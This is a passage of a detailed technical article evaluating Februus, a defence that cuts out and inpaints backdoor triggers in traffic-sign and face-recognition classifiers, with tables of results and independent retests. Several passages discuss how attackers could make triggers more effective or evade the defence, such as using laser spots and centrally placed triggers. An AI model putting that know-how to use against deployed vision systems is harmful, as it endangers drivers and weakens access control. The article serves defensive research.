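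If a high removal threshold in Februus leaves a strip of the trigger in the picture, the generator might extend the strip back into the hole and restore part of the trigger. The risk may be smaller than with DeepFill-v1, because Februus uses the network of Iizuka and colleagues, which lacks DeepFill-v1's layer for reusing patches from the rest of the image. Cutting slightly beyond the edge of the mask would reduce the risk further, but it would also make the hole larger.

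### Plausible content that changes the label

Yu and colleagues note that many different fillings can suit the same surroundings, and a good inpainter may produce one that is very different from the original. In another test, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and inpainted the holes, which gave realistic pictures with no bird in them. A classifier named 92.3% of the birds correctly in the original photographs. It named 13.3% correctly when the hole was grey, probably in part because the bird's outline remained visible, and 8.9% after inpainting.

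If the hole covers a sticker on a sign, the inpainter replaces the sticker with something that suits the sign, which is what the defender wants. But if the hole covers the object, the same behaviour removes the evidence for the correct label. Iizuka and colleagues report that their network failed most often on partly covered people and animals. In one picture, it continued the background trees where a boy's head should have been.

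Classes that differ only in a small region, such as speed limit signs, are most at risk. Suppose a classifier must distinguish limits of 30, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and Februus cuts out the first digit. The squared error favours a blurred mixture of the five digits. The discriminators reject this blur but accept any sharp digit. If the five limits are equally common and nothing else in the picture reveals the limit, no inpainter can be right more than one time in five. A more realistic inpainter may even make the mistake harder to notice, since the classifier's confidence could be low for a smear but will be high for a sharp 8.

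Stop signs are much safer, since their colour and shape remain. The danger is that the hole hides everything that distinguishes two classes, which becomes more likely as the hole grows. Faces carry a similar risk, because the inpainter may paint convincing eyes that don't resemble the person's own. Iizuka and colleagues asked ten people to judge completed faces, and the participants took 77% of them for real photographs. However, the study tested whether the faces looked natural, not whether they still looked like the same person.

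### A loss term for the correct label

Neither term in the generator's loss depends on the image's label. A filling that turns a 30 into an 80 may differ from the original in only a few pixels and still look real, so both terms penalize it little or not at all. As a possible improvement, Doan and colleagues suggest training the GAN on labelled data with an additional loss term that rewards the classifier's accuracy on restored images.

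Others had already built similar terms into inpainters. *Identity Preserving Face Completion for Large Ocular Region Occlusion* (2018) adds an identity loss to the usual reconstruction and adversarial losses, so that the completed face still matches the person. *Context-Aware Semantic Inpainting* uses a classifier to measure how well the filled region restores the image's meaning.

For Februus, such a term has two drawbacks. It needs labels, which the rest of the inpainter's training does not, and, more seriously, it relies on a classifier that has a backdoor. When a training image belongs to the attacker's target class, painting the trigger into the hole would reliably produce the correct label. The other loss terms would discourage this, and the trigger would cause errors on images of other classes, but the generator could still learn to paint something like the trigger whenever an image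 resembles the target class.

The first drawback looks avoidable in the same way as for the removal threshold, by rewarding unchanged answers instead of correct ones. The second would remain unless another, trusted classifier supplied the answers. That classifier could be less accurate than the suspect one, as long as it could tell a 30 from an 80.

### Trust in the inpainter

The assumption that the attacker cannot interfere with the inpainter's training is reasonable if the defender trains the inpainter, but less so if they download it for the same reasons they downloaded the classifier. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can plant backdoors in generative purifiers too.

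The README for the code that Doan and colleagues released ends with the unfinished item "add the training code". A defender who needs an inpainter for a different kind of image therefore has to rebuild the training procedure from the paper.

The inpainter's training images also need to be trustworthy. If they come from the classifier's supplier, some may contain the trigger. A random mask will sometimes cover only part of a trigger, and the reconstruction term then rewards the generator for painting the missing part. When Februus later cuts out only part of a trigger, an inpainter trained on such images could restore the part that was removed.

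## Results on traffic signs, with CIFAR-10 for comparison

In 2020, Doan and colleagues ran Februus on complete test sets, with an inpainter and a removal threshold for each task. Their results include two traffic-sign datasets and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. CIFAR-10 is a useful comparison because its animals and vehicles usually have several recognisable parts, whereas two traffic signs may differ in a single digit.

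### The networks and their triggers

Each task has its own backdoored network, trigger and target class.

| | German signs (GTSRB) | Belgian signs (BTSR) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 43 | 62 | 10 |
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 |
| Test images | 12,630 | 2,534 | 10,000 |
| Network | 7 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | ResNet18 | 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers |
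| Trigger | Post-it note | Flower sticker, 32 × 32 | Flower, 8 × 8 |
| Share of the image covered | Not stated | 2.04% | 6.25% |
| Target class | Speed limit | Speed limit | Horse |

All three backdoored networks look normal on clean images. In an earlier version of the paper, Doan and colleagues also trained networks without a backdoor. These reached accuracies of 96.60% on the German signs, 96.63% on the Belgian signs and 90.34% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than those of the backdoored networks.

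### Before and after Februus

Without Februus, every trigger worked every time. The table gives the 2020 results.

| Task | Attack success without Februus | Attack success with Februus | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian signs | 100% | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
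| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% | 90.18% |

On the German signs, an attack success rate of 0.00% means the attack failed on every image, since a single success among about 12,000 would round to 0.01%. On the Belgian signs, 0.12% is about three images. The rates must exclude images of the target class. In CIFAR-10 that class is horses, which make up a tenth of the test images, so a rate as low as 0.25% would be very unlikely if they were counted.

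The recovered accuracies are the more impressive result. After the repair, the networks classified stickered signs almost as well as clean signs without Februus. The gap was 0.14 percentage points on the German signs and 0.06 on the Belgian ones. It was larger on CIFAR-10, at 0.71 points, perhaps because the flower covers three times as large a share of the image as the Belgian sticker.

Februus's developers chose the networks and triggers for these tests. A later section describes tests that other groups, including Sun and colleagues, have since run themselves. Another section returns to the Belgian signs with a backdoor trained to hide its trigger from the heatmap.

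### Clean signs lose more than stickered ones

Februus raised the error rate on clean German signs from 3.22% to 4.87% and on clean Belgian signs from 2.96% to 4.40%, increases of about half. On the German test set, that is about 210 more misread signs. On CIFAR-10, errors rose by only 7%, from 9.21% to 9.82%. Doan and colleagues' abstract reports "no loss of performance for sanitized inputs, Trojaned or benign", which is nearly true for triggered signs but not for clean ones.

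When a sign has no sticker, Februus probably cuts out the digits or the symbol. CIFAR-10 photographs are less affected by such cuts, since a horse with its head removed still has a visible body and legs. The coarser heatmap for the German signs may also contribute to the difference. Cutting holes of the same size at random places on clean signs would show how much position matters, but Doan and colleagues report no such test.

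The exact size of the gap is uncertain. In the earlier version of the paper, the German traffic sign network with Februus scored 96.48% on triggered images and 95.56% on clean ones, a gap of 0.92 points. In the final version, clean images again scored lower, by 1.51 points.

A loss of 1.65 points may seem a fair price for stopping an attack that always works. But almost every sign that a car meets is clean. On the German signs, Februus gains 96.64 points on each triggered image, where accuracy would otherwise be zero, and loses 1.65 points on each clean one. If p is the share of signs with a trigger, the gains and losses balance when

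96.64 · p = 1.65 · (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 1.7%, or about one sign in 60. Below that, Februus causes more errors than it prevents. If the network has no backdoor at all, the cost buys nothing.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which favours leaving Februus out. An attacker can choose a stop sign at a busy junction and make the car read it as a speed limit, while many of the accidental errors may be harmless. Some accidental errors do matter, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. Doan and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, so we can't tell whether the roughly 210 additional errors are spread over all the signs or are mainly on speed limit signs.

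### Comparison with repaired networks

Doan and colleagues also compare their result on German traffic signs with figures from two defences that repair the network. For Neural Cleanse, they quote an attack success rate of 0.14% and an accuracy of 92.91%. For DeepInspect, which also reconstructs a likely trigger from the network, they quote 3% and 97.1%. The 3% applies when the defender has clean data, and they put the rate at around 8% otherwise.

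In the comparison, Februus has an attack success rate of 0.00% and an accuracy of 96.64%, which is the recovered accuracy on triggered images. The accuracies for Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect come from retrained networks and were probably measured on clean images. If so, the comparable figure for Februus is 95.13%, which is better than Neural Cleanse and worse than DeepInspect. Either way, the comparison is rough because each group trained its own networks. Februus has a clearer advantage on attack success, and it needs no retraining.

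### Larger triggers

Doan and colleagues then enlarged the trigger on the German signs, using a separate backdoored network for each size. Recovered accuracy began to decline once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image (12 by 12 pixels). At 25% (16 by 16 pixels), it had fallen to 80.61%, while attack success had risen only to 1.93%.

| Trigger on German signs | True label | Attacker's label | Another wrong label |
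|---|---|---|---|
| Standard size | 96.64% | 0.00% | about 3% |
| 25% of the image | 80.61% | 1.93% | about 17% |

The attacker can now make the car mistake only about one sign in 50 for a speed limit, but the car still misreads almost one sign in five. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants the car to miss a stop sign.

The two measures diverge because they depend on different parts of the picture. To block the attack, Februus has to remove enough of the trigger that the backdoor no longer activates, and almost any inpainting will do as long as it doesn't resemble the trigger. To recover the label, the classifier needs enough of the real sign, and the part under the sticker is missing whether or not Februus cuts the sticker out. Suppose a round sign is 26 pixels across in a 32 by 32 picture. Its area is about 531 pixels, and a 16 by 16 Post-it note in the middle hides 256 of them,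 or 48%. On a speed limit sign, that could be most of the number, which the inpainter would have to guess.

Remains of the sticker may also contribute to the problem. A 16-by-16-pixel trigger fills at least four cells of the German network's heatmap, and the removal threshold of 0.8 is high. If only the two hottest cells exceed it, half of the sticker stays in the picture. The remaining part may no longer activate the backdoor, but it still covers part of the sign.

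Doan and colleagues do not report how accurately a network without a backdoor classifies signs when a sticker covers a quarter of the picture. Such a network would presumably also make more mistakes, so some of the 16-point drop probably comes from covering so much of the picture, not from a fault in Februus.

They suggest training the inpainter on more unlabelled images, though this cannot reveal a hidden digit. They also point out that Neural Cleanse could not detect triggers larger than 8 by 8 pixels on this task, and that people would easily notice a sticker that covers a quarter of the picture.

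### Running time

Februus has to process every sign before the car can act on it, so its speed matters. Doan and colleagues measured its average processing time over 100 images on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a desktop graphics card.

| Task | Added time per image |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.32 ms |
| Belgian signs | 6.49 ms |
| German signs | 8.01 ms |
| Faces | 29.86 ms |

The Belgian images have 49 times as many pixels as the German ones but took slightly less time, so image size is not the main factor here. The face images are the same size as the Belgian ones but took more than four times as long. The main difference between these two tasks is the classifier, which is a large VGG-16 for the faces and a much lighter ResNet18 for the signs. A larger classifier should therefore mean a longer delay, even with the same inpainter.

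Doan and colleagues compare these times with a delay of about 100 ms, which they describe as acceptable for the self-driving systems of Google, Uber and Tesla. At 8 ms, Februus would use 8% of that. They say a high-resolution camera should not slow Februus down, because the classifier receives only the part of the picture containing the sign. In one recognition system they cite, these parts were 13 to 250 pixels in size, a range that includes the image sizes in both of their sign tasks.

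The method therefore looks fast enough, but with less time to spare than the averages suggest. The car must also find the signs and decide what to do within the 100 ms. Repairing four signs from one camera frame, one after another, would take 32 ms. A car's computer may also be slower than a desktop graphics card, or busy with other work, and for a safety system the slowest cases matter more than the average.

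### Stamped triggers and photographed ones

Doan and colleagues chose triggers that a person could put into a real scene, but stamped them onto the test images digitally. A stamped sticker is the same pattern of pixels in every picture, while a real one looks different depending on distance, viewing angle, light and blur. This variation can weaken the attack, but it can also make the trigger harder to find.

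In the earlier version of their paper, Doan and colleagues observe that a more successful trigger is harder to hide, because the more strongly it drives the network, the easier its effect is to detect. Their triggers worked 100% of the time, so by this reasoning they were easy to detect. A photographed trigger that works 90% of the time might produce a weaker peak on the heatmap, and Februus could then cut out only part of the trigger.

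When Februus appeared, there was little evidence on physical triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) mentions Gu and colleagues' photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note as an isolated example, and tests seven everyday objects as triggers. Later experiments on signs show that physical attacks work well, though less reliably than digital ones. In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues used chipped paint at the edge of a sign as the trigger and took 1,000 photographs of 10 real signs. Against a ResNet50 trained on the German signs, the attack succeeded on 99.70% of digital images and 93.5% of the photographs.

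Distance and light can matter much more than this. In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues painted a trigger in transparent fluorescent ink that is visible only under an ultraviolet lamp. They photographed a sign outdoors from 1 to 4 metres away. In daylight the attack worked at least 90% of the time at up to 2 metres, but from 3 metres the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night it still worked at 4 metres, though only half of the time at one viewing angle. They tested seven defences, all of which inspect or repair the network, so their results do not show how well inpainting would work against this attack.

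No published test appears to have tried Februus, or any other defence with a generative inpainter, on photographs of real signs that carry a trigger. The closest experiment is in *LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used coloured laser spots on real traffic signs as triggers. The first version of the attack succeeded on fewer than 40% of the photographs. The researchers then tuned the size, opacity and other properties of the simulated spots in the training data, and success rose to between 90.5% and 95.3%, depending on the laser. Placing the simulated spots at random worked better than placing them in the centre, so an attacker targeting real roads has a reason to avoid the fixed central position used for the flower sticker on the Belgian signs.

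Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the spots by searching each photograph for regions with the laser's colour and shape, masking them, and filling the gaps by interpolating from nearby pixels. Attack success stayed above 48%, and accuracy on normal signs fell by 14%. The defence missed many spots because steep angles and changing light distorted their shape and colour, and it flagged parts of ordinary signs as laser spots.

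This defence follows the same steps as Februus but uses simpler components, so the result does not carry over directly. Xu and colleagues gave their defence a description of the trigger, which Februus does not need. Februus locates the regions that most influence the classifier's output, so a distorted spot that still activates the backdoor should still appear on the heatmap. Its GAN should also fill holes better than interpolation does. But the damage to normal signs is a concern for Februus too, because it removes part of every clean sign by design, and its loss of 1.65 points was measured on a standard test set with a threshold tuned for the task.

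In the same experiments, STRIP, a detector that flags suspicious inputs at run time, missed 63% of the photographs with laser spots. Xu and colleagues think this is because the real spots varied so much.

Lasers and fluorescent ink also weaken the argument that large triggers are unrealistic because people would notice them. A sticker may stay on a sign for days, but a laser spot has to be there only while the car's camera is capturing the sign. An attacker could therefore use a larger trigger with less risk of being noticed, and Wu and colleagues found that larger triggers generally worked better. On digital images of German signs, their attack succeeded 53.12% of the time when the pattern covered 1% of the image and 97.22% when it covered 10%. A 10% trigger is still smaller than the 14% at which Februus began to recover fewer labels, but attackers have a reason to use larger ones.

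A car also has to find a sign before it can classify it. In a later project, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, including all three of Februus's inventors, show real stop, give-way and speed limit signs with triggers that make an object detector overlook them. Februus as tested on signs would not help against this attack, because it repairs cropped pictures of signs, and a sign that the detector overlooks is never cropped.

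Cost is one reason for the lack of physical tests. *REAP* (2023) calls real-world evaluation "exceptionally costly" and offers a compromise for adversarial patches, stickers that can fool a network even if it has no backdoor. It provides more than 14,000 signs from real street photographs, with the information needed to fit a digital patch to each sign's angle and lighting. Before running physical tests, researchers could fit backdoor triggers to the same signs and measure how often Februus still finds them.

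## Results on face recognition

Doan and colleagues considered face recognition the most complex of their tasks and tested several harder attacks on it. When an inpainter repaints part of a face, the result has to look like one particular person, whereas a repainted traffic sign has to match one of a few dozen standard designs.

### The network and the main result

Their network identifies 170 people picked at random from VGGFace2. They used 48,498 images for training and 12,322 for testing, or about 285 and 72 per person. They started from a VGG-16 that could already recognise faces, kept its first ten layers unchanged and retrained the last six. They trained on only clean images for the first 5 of 15 passes over the data, then added the poisoned ones. They chose this set-up because users with little data of their own often build face recognition systems this way.

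The triggers were a tattoo on the face and a small flag on the shirt. The backdoored network is meant to identify anyone wearing the trigger as the target person, who may have access to rooms the wearer cannot enter.

In the 2020 tests, Februus reduced attack success to 0.00%, with a recovered accuracy of 91.78%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points, or about nine test images. A network without a backdoor reached 91.84%, so by these figures the defence barely reduces accuracy. However, other researchers later measured a much lower clean accuracy with Februus on VGGFace2, as the next section describes.

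Doan and colleagues give a single set of face recognition figures, without separate results for the tattoo and flag triggers. The difference between the triggers could matter because removing a flag leaves the face intact.

### Several triggers and triggers in several pieces

For each harder attack, Doan and colleagues built another backdoored network for the same 170 people. These are their 2020 results.

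| Attack | Attack success without Februus | Attack success with Februus | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 100% | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% | 91.79% |
| Two triggers, one target | 100% | 0.01% | 91.28% | 91.87% | 90.56% |
| Different triggers, different targets | 100% | 0.04% | 91.80% | 91.87% | 91.02% |
| Trigger in several pieces | 100% | 0.32% | 91.42% | 91.81% | 91.36% |
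| Backdoor for 50 people | 97.95% | 15.24% | 83.61% | 90.72% | 89.60% |

The attack with two triggers and one target stamped a Vietnamese flag on 10% of the training images and a British flag on another 10%. Either flag then made the network identify the input as the same person. In the next attack, each trigger had its own target. Earlier work had shown that this could fool Neural Cleanse and its improved version, TABOR. Both methods search the network for triggers, so extra triggers can interfere with the search.

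Februus makes a new heatmap for every picture, so the number of triggers the network has learned should matter little as long as the picture contains only one. A photograph with two triggers for different targets could be harder. The heatmap shows the evidence for the predicted class, so Februus might remove only the trigger behind that prediction, and the network could then predict the other trigger's target. A second run on the restored picture would probably remove the remaining trigger. Doan and colleagues report no test of this.

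When a trigger has several pieces, Februus must remove and inpaint several regions. The removal threshold is probably the weak point, because a piece that contributes much less to the network's prediction than the strongest one may stay in the image. The attack still succeeded only 0.32% of the time, perhaps because the network had learned the pieces together and one piece alone rarely activated the backdoor.

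Doan and colleagues also moved triggers to other positions after training. They show examples of triggers that Februus removed and report that the heatmap located triggers regardless of position, but they give no success rates. A trigger may also work less well in a position where it never appeared during training, so these examples are weaker evidence than the figures in the table.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.45 to 1.31 percentage points in the four harder attacks, compared with 0.07 in the main test, so the main test looks like a favourable case. In both attacks with several triggers, the network also did better on triggered images than on clean ones, by 0.72 and 0.78 points. The traffic-sign networks had shown the same pattern.

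### A backdoor that works for only 50 people

In the last attack, the trigger is meant to work only for certain people. Doan and colleagues picked 50 of the 170 people at random and poisoned only their images. In an office, these could be employees who want the door camera to identify them as the director. A guard who tested the trigger on someone else would usually see nothing wrong.

The trigger succeeded on 97.95% of images of the 50 people and up to 17.7% of images of others, so the network had not fully learned to ignore the trigger on other people. Februus reduced attack success on the 50 to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues describe this as the first measured defence against such an attack, and note that the detector STRIP cannot detect it.

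A success rate of 15.24% is still high for a door lock. If attempts were independent, an impostor who tried five times would have a 56% chance of getting in. In practice, attempts by the same person would probably be similar, so some impostors would succeed almost every time and others almost never.

The recovered accuracy of 83.61% is also hard to interpret. Together with the attack success rate, it leaves only 1.15% for other wrong answers, although the same network with Februus misidentifies 10.4% of clean images. Perhaps the 50 people are unusually easy to recognise, or most of the difficult photographs are still identified as the target. Recovered accuracy may also cover triggered images of all 170 people, while attack success covers only the 50. In that case, accuracy on the 50 would be below 83.61%, at about 76% (0.848 × 0.896) if the usual error rate applied whenever the attack failed.

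Doan and colleagues do not explain why this attack is harder, but a likely reason is that the network has to combine the trigger with features of the 50 faces. An ordinary trigger has to work on every face, so the network learns to rely on it alone. In this attack, the heatmap for the target should therefore include parts of the face as well as the trigger.

Suppose the eyes reach 1.0 on the heatmap and the trigger only 0.6. A removal threshold of 0.7 cuts out the eyes and leaves the trigger. The rest of the face may still be enough for the network to identify which of the 50 people it shows, and the backdoor still works. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the trigger, but also more of clean faces. This fits the trade-off between attack success and accuracy that Doan and colleagues report. Testing this explanation would require counting how often the removed region misses the trigger, which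 they do not report.

If the explanation is right, attackers could strengthen the backdoor by adding triggered photographs of the other 120 people, labeled with their correct names. This should reduce the leak and tie the backdoor more closely to the 50 faces. A defender might respond by running Februus a second time, since the trigger could be the hottest region once the eyes have been removed. But the defender would have to do this to every picture, which would cut another hole in each clean face.

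### Whether a repainted face is still the same person

On a clean face, Februus probably cuts out something around the eyes or nose. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, note that these regions dominate when a network compares two faces. They also repainted one feature at a time, such as the nose or eyebrows, to create faces that a recognition network would treat as someone else. Because they selected the repainted faces for this effect, their work shows that a small change can alter who the network recognizes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

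Recent inpainters produce very realistic faces, but these often don't resemble any particular person. In *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested inpainters on VGGFace2 photographs of people who were not in the training data. They covered the eyes and brows, the lower face, the whole face or random regions. A recognition network then compared each result with the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated people score near 0.

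An ordinary diffusion inpainter scored 0.312, while Ding and colleagues' model, which also received five other photographs of the person, scored 0.672. On a common measure of realism, where lower is better, they scored a much closer 17.50 and 16.85. A defender who judged an inpainter by how natural its faces look could therefore miss most of the difference.

Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, found that covering the eyes hid a person's identity best, followed by the nose and then the mouth. After an ordinary diffusion model filled in the eye region, the similarity to the original was 0.62, and it rose to 0.78 when the model also received a numerical description of the person's face. They computed this description from the uncovered original image, which a defender does not have.

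The older paper *Identity Preserving Face Completion for Large Ocular Region Occlusion* used a recognition program to judge whether faces still showed the same person after a large region around the eyes was repainted. Only 45.9% passed with Iizuka and colleagues' method, the type of inpainter that Februus uses. The method from *Generative Face Completion* reached 57.3%, and a network given a reference photograph of the person reached 93.2%.

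Reference photographs help a great deal, but Februus cannot easily use them. To pick the right ones, it would have to know who is in the picture, which is what the classifier is supposed to find out. If it relied on the classifier's first answer, which for a triggered image is the attacker's target, it would paint the target's eyes into the hole and help the attacker. The network in the 2018 comparison copied features such as thick eyebrows and eye colour from the reference photograph when it showed the wrong person.

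Given these findings, a loss of only 0.07 points on clean faces is surprising. Part of the reason may be that Februus makes small holes, since even five cells of the face network's heatmap cover only about 2.5% of the image. The task is also fairly easy, because the network only has to choose among 170 people and may be able to recognize them from the hair, the shape of the face and whatever else is left.

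Februus's inpainter also had an advantage, because its training images show the same 170 people as the test images. *Eye In-Painting with Exemplar Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains that a network without a reference paints eyes from similar faces in its training data, so it loses an unusual eye shape. For Februus, the most similar face in the training data may have been the person's own. The inpainter would have no photographs of someone who joined the system later unless the defender trained it again.

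### Recognition before and after completion

Several studies have measured how often a recogniser correctly identifies repainted faces, which similarity scores do not show. Most used face masks or other objects that cover part of the face, and they usually compared the repainted face with one that still had the object on it. Februus has to remove the object because it may be the trigger, so a comparison with a face where a blank patch replaces the object would be more useful.

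Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MoDE*, used a diffusion model to paint several possible faces under a mask. A second network then weighted each of these faces and the masked original. On the LFW collection, with masks added digitally, the recogniser ArcFace correctly identified 64.6% of people before inpainting and 71.4% after. On masked celebrities in photographs from the web, it improved only from 22.0% to 22.5%, and another recogniser, FaceNet, fell from 8.6% to 7.6%.

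Februus could adopt the idea of several fillings, but it could not keep the original image as a safeguard because that image may contain the trigger. It could perhaps keep the version with the blank patch instead.

*Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting* (2024) compares five inpainters using two face recognisers. All five made recognition more accurate than it was on masked faces, but none restored the accuracy achieved on uncovered faces. The best inpainter recovered 79% of the lost accuracy with one recogniser and 60% with the other.

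Mathai, Masi and AbdAlmageed (2019), in *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?*, use the inpainter closest to the one in Februus. Both have a global and a local discriminator and the same loss with a gradient penalty. They added microphones, hands, sunglasses and caps to photographs, gave the inpainter the object's location, and used two recognisers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Completion helped in seven of the eight combinations of object and recogniser. With caps, one recogniser did worse after completion.

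| Study and recogniser | Hidden by | Face uncovered | Object left in place | Face repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting*, ArcFace | Face mask | 76.44% | 70.04% | 73.87% |
| Mathai and colleagues, VGGFace2 | Hands | 98.25% | 93.10% | 95.53% |
| Mathai and colleagues, VGGFace2 | Sunglasses | 98.25% | 92.88% | 95.12% |
| Mathai and colleagues, ResFace101 | Cap | 99.28% | 95.25% | 93.62% |

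The percentages are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differ. In the two VGGFace2 rows, completion recovered a little less than half of the performance lost because of the object.

Whether completion helps can depend on the inpainter. In *Masked Face Recognition with Generative-to-Discriminative Representations*, Ge, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined four inpainters with four recognisers. A VGGFace2 recogniser reached 91.45% on faces with digital masks. It did worse after the inpainter from *Generative Face Completion* filled in the covered part, but reached between 94% and 95% with the newer inpainter ICT. Ge and colleagues suspect that the weaker inpainter handled the masks poorly and left similar patterns in different faces.

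Treating every image can also lower accuracy when most images need no correction. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) tested generative models that correct the pose of a face and restore its detail. Applied to every image, they lowered ArcFace's accuracy from 89.5% to 77.8%. They corrected 31.9% of its mistakes, so for accuracy to fall this far, they must also have turned about one in six of its correct answers into mistakes. FaceNet's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.7%. It would have reached 84.4% if the models had treated only the images that FaceNet got wrong.

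Februus also processes every image, but it changes only the region it removes and inpaints, so it should do much less damage than a method that redraws the face. The comparison still supports adding a check before the repair, if a defender can find one that reliably detects suspicious images.

### A flag on the shirt or sunglasses over the eyes

The position of the trigger determines how much of this evidence applies. If Februus finds a flag on a shirt, it repaints cloth and leaves the face unchanged. Removing a small tattoo from a cheek replaces some skin but leaves the eyes, nose and mouth intact. Accuracy could therefore plausibly recover to near the clean level in both cases.

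Sunglasses would be a much harder test, because the picture contains no information about the wearer's eyes whether or not Februus removes the glasses. Mathai and colleagues also measured how often a recogniser picked the right person from a gallery. It did so for 97.28% of uncovered faces, 84.43% of faces with sunglasses and 89.68% of faces whose covered area had been filled in. When they set the system to accept no more than 1% of strangers, the figures were 82.69%, 41.79% and 56.48%. Even if Februus blocked every attack that used sunglasses, the recogniser could therefore still misidentify many of the wearers.

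Attackers have a reason to choose triggers near the centre of the face. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ten volunteers wore real objects in front of a camera. When a quarter of a VGG-16's training data was poisoned, sunglasses activated the backdoor 100% of the time and a bandana 98%, but earrings only 69%. The researchers traced the difference to position, because their networks relied on the centre of the face and made little use of its edge.

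Doan and colleagues' flags worked every time, although by that reasoning a flag on a shirt should be a poor trigger. Their flags were digital and identical in every picture, which makes them easier to learn. They also retrained six layers, three of them convolutional, so their network could learn new filters for a flag. The other group retrained only the last two layers, so its networks relied on filters for faces. An attacker who controls the whole training, as Februus assumes, can choose either position. Doan and colleagues report no test with a trigger that covers the eyes or the mouth.

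## Retests on other networks and at other thresholds

All the Februus results reported so far in this article come from networks that Doan and colleagues trained and attacked themselves. Sun and colleagues ran Februus on their own backdoored networks, as a white-box baseline for their masked-autoencoder defence. They posted the results in 2023 and revised the paper in August 2025. On the type of small network used for CIFAR-10 in 2020, Februus did about as well as before. On larger networks, it often ruined many clean images, left the backdoor working, or both.

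### How the retest worked

The triggers were small. On CIFAR-10 and the German signs, they included single pixels, squares of 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels, and checkerboards. On faces, they were five icons, including the Twitter bird. A 3 by 3 square covers less than 1% of a 32 by 32 image, while the flower in the 2020 test covered 6.25%. Sun and colleagues averaged each result over 14 random target classes or initialisations, so one network's chance result should not affect the averages much.

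They filled the holes with the inpainters that Doan and colleagues had released, so they could not test Februus on ImageNet, for which no such inpainter exists.

They did not keep the original heatmaps, because they found that Grad-CAM did not generalise to complex networks. They tried two later variants instead, XGradCAM and GradCAM++, and chose the best layer for each network. Grad-CAM weights a feature map by its average gradient, whereas XGradCAM counts a cell more heavily if the filter responded strongly there:

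w_k = Σ_i Σ_j [ A_k(i, j) / S_k ] · ∂s / ∂A_k(i, j), where S_k is the sum of all values in A_k

GradCAM++ uses second-order information to weight the positive gradients cell by cell, and it tends to highlight more of an object. Using it at the same removal threshold should therefore usually remove a larger region of the image.

Sun and colleagues assumed that a defender has no labelled images for tuning the threshold, so for each attack they tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and kept the value with the highest average of clean and recovered accuracy. This selection favours Februus because it requires triggered images with known labels, which a real defender would not have.

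### Three networks for the same photographs

The clearest comparison uses CIFAR-10 and a 3 by 3 checkerboard trigger on three networks. For each network, the table gives results for the better of the two heatmap variants, judged by the same average.

| Network | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Recovered accuracy | Attack success with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 1.5% |
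| ResNet18 | 92.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 6.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.8% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 15.1% |

The first row is close to the 2020 result, even though the trigger is much smaller and the heatmap method is different. This is good evidence that the original CIFAR-10 figures were sound. It also makes it less likely that Sun and colleagues got the results in the other two rows because they ran Februus incorrectly.

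With the other heatmap variant, VGG-16 kept a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but the attack still succeeded half the time. It is unclear from this comparison which variant is better, because the variant names for these results are swapped between the two versions of the paper.

Weakly blurring every image protected the ResNet18 better than Februus did. When Sun and colleagues tried it, clean accuracy was 90.5%, recovered accuracy was 90.0%, and the attack success rate was 2.3%. Blurring needs neither the network's weights nor an inpainter, but it works only if the trigger's details are fine enough to blur away. When the trigger was a single coloured pixel, the attack still succeeded 99.4% of the time after the same blur.

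### Faces

The retest also used 170 people from VGGFace2, but the results were far worse than in 2020.

| Network and heatmap | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Recovered accuracy | Attack success with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM (2020 test) | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, XGradCAM | 91.5% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 17.7% |
| VGG-16, GradCAM++ | 91.5% | 80.5% | 77.1% | 16.1% |
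| ResNet50, XGradCAM | 95.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 5.8% |
| ResNet50, GradCAM++ | 95.5% | 63.1% | 89.4% | 5.9% |

With the ResNet50, Februus recognised people far more often when the picture contained a trigger. The gap was 24 points, compared with at most 1.5 for the traffic signs, which had shown the same pattern. The likely cause is also the same. The evidence in a clean face is spread out, so Februus cuts a larger hole and the inpainter has to generate much of the person.

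The released inpainter may be part of the problem if it was not trained on these faces. The paper cites the Februus paper for its choice of 170 people but does not make clear whether they are the same people. But the inpainter can't be the main problem, because attacks using four of the five icons almost never succeeded after the defence, and the recovered accuracies given for two of those icons are about 95%, nearly as high as without any defence. Attacks using the fifth icon still succeeded on about 29% of images, which accounts for almost all of the 5.8% average.

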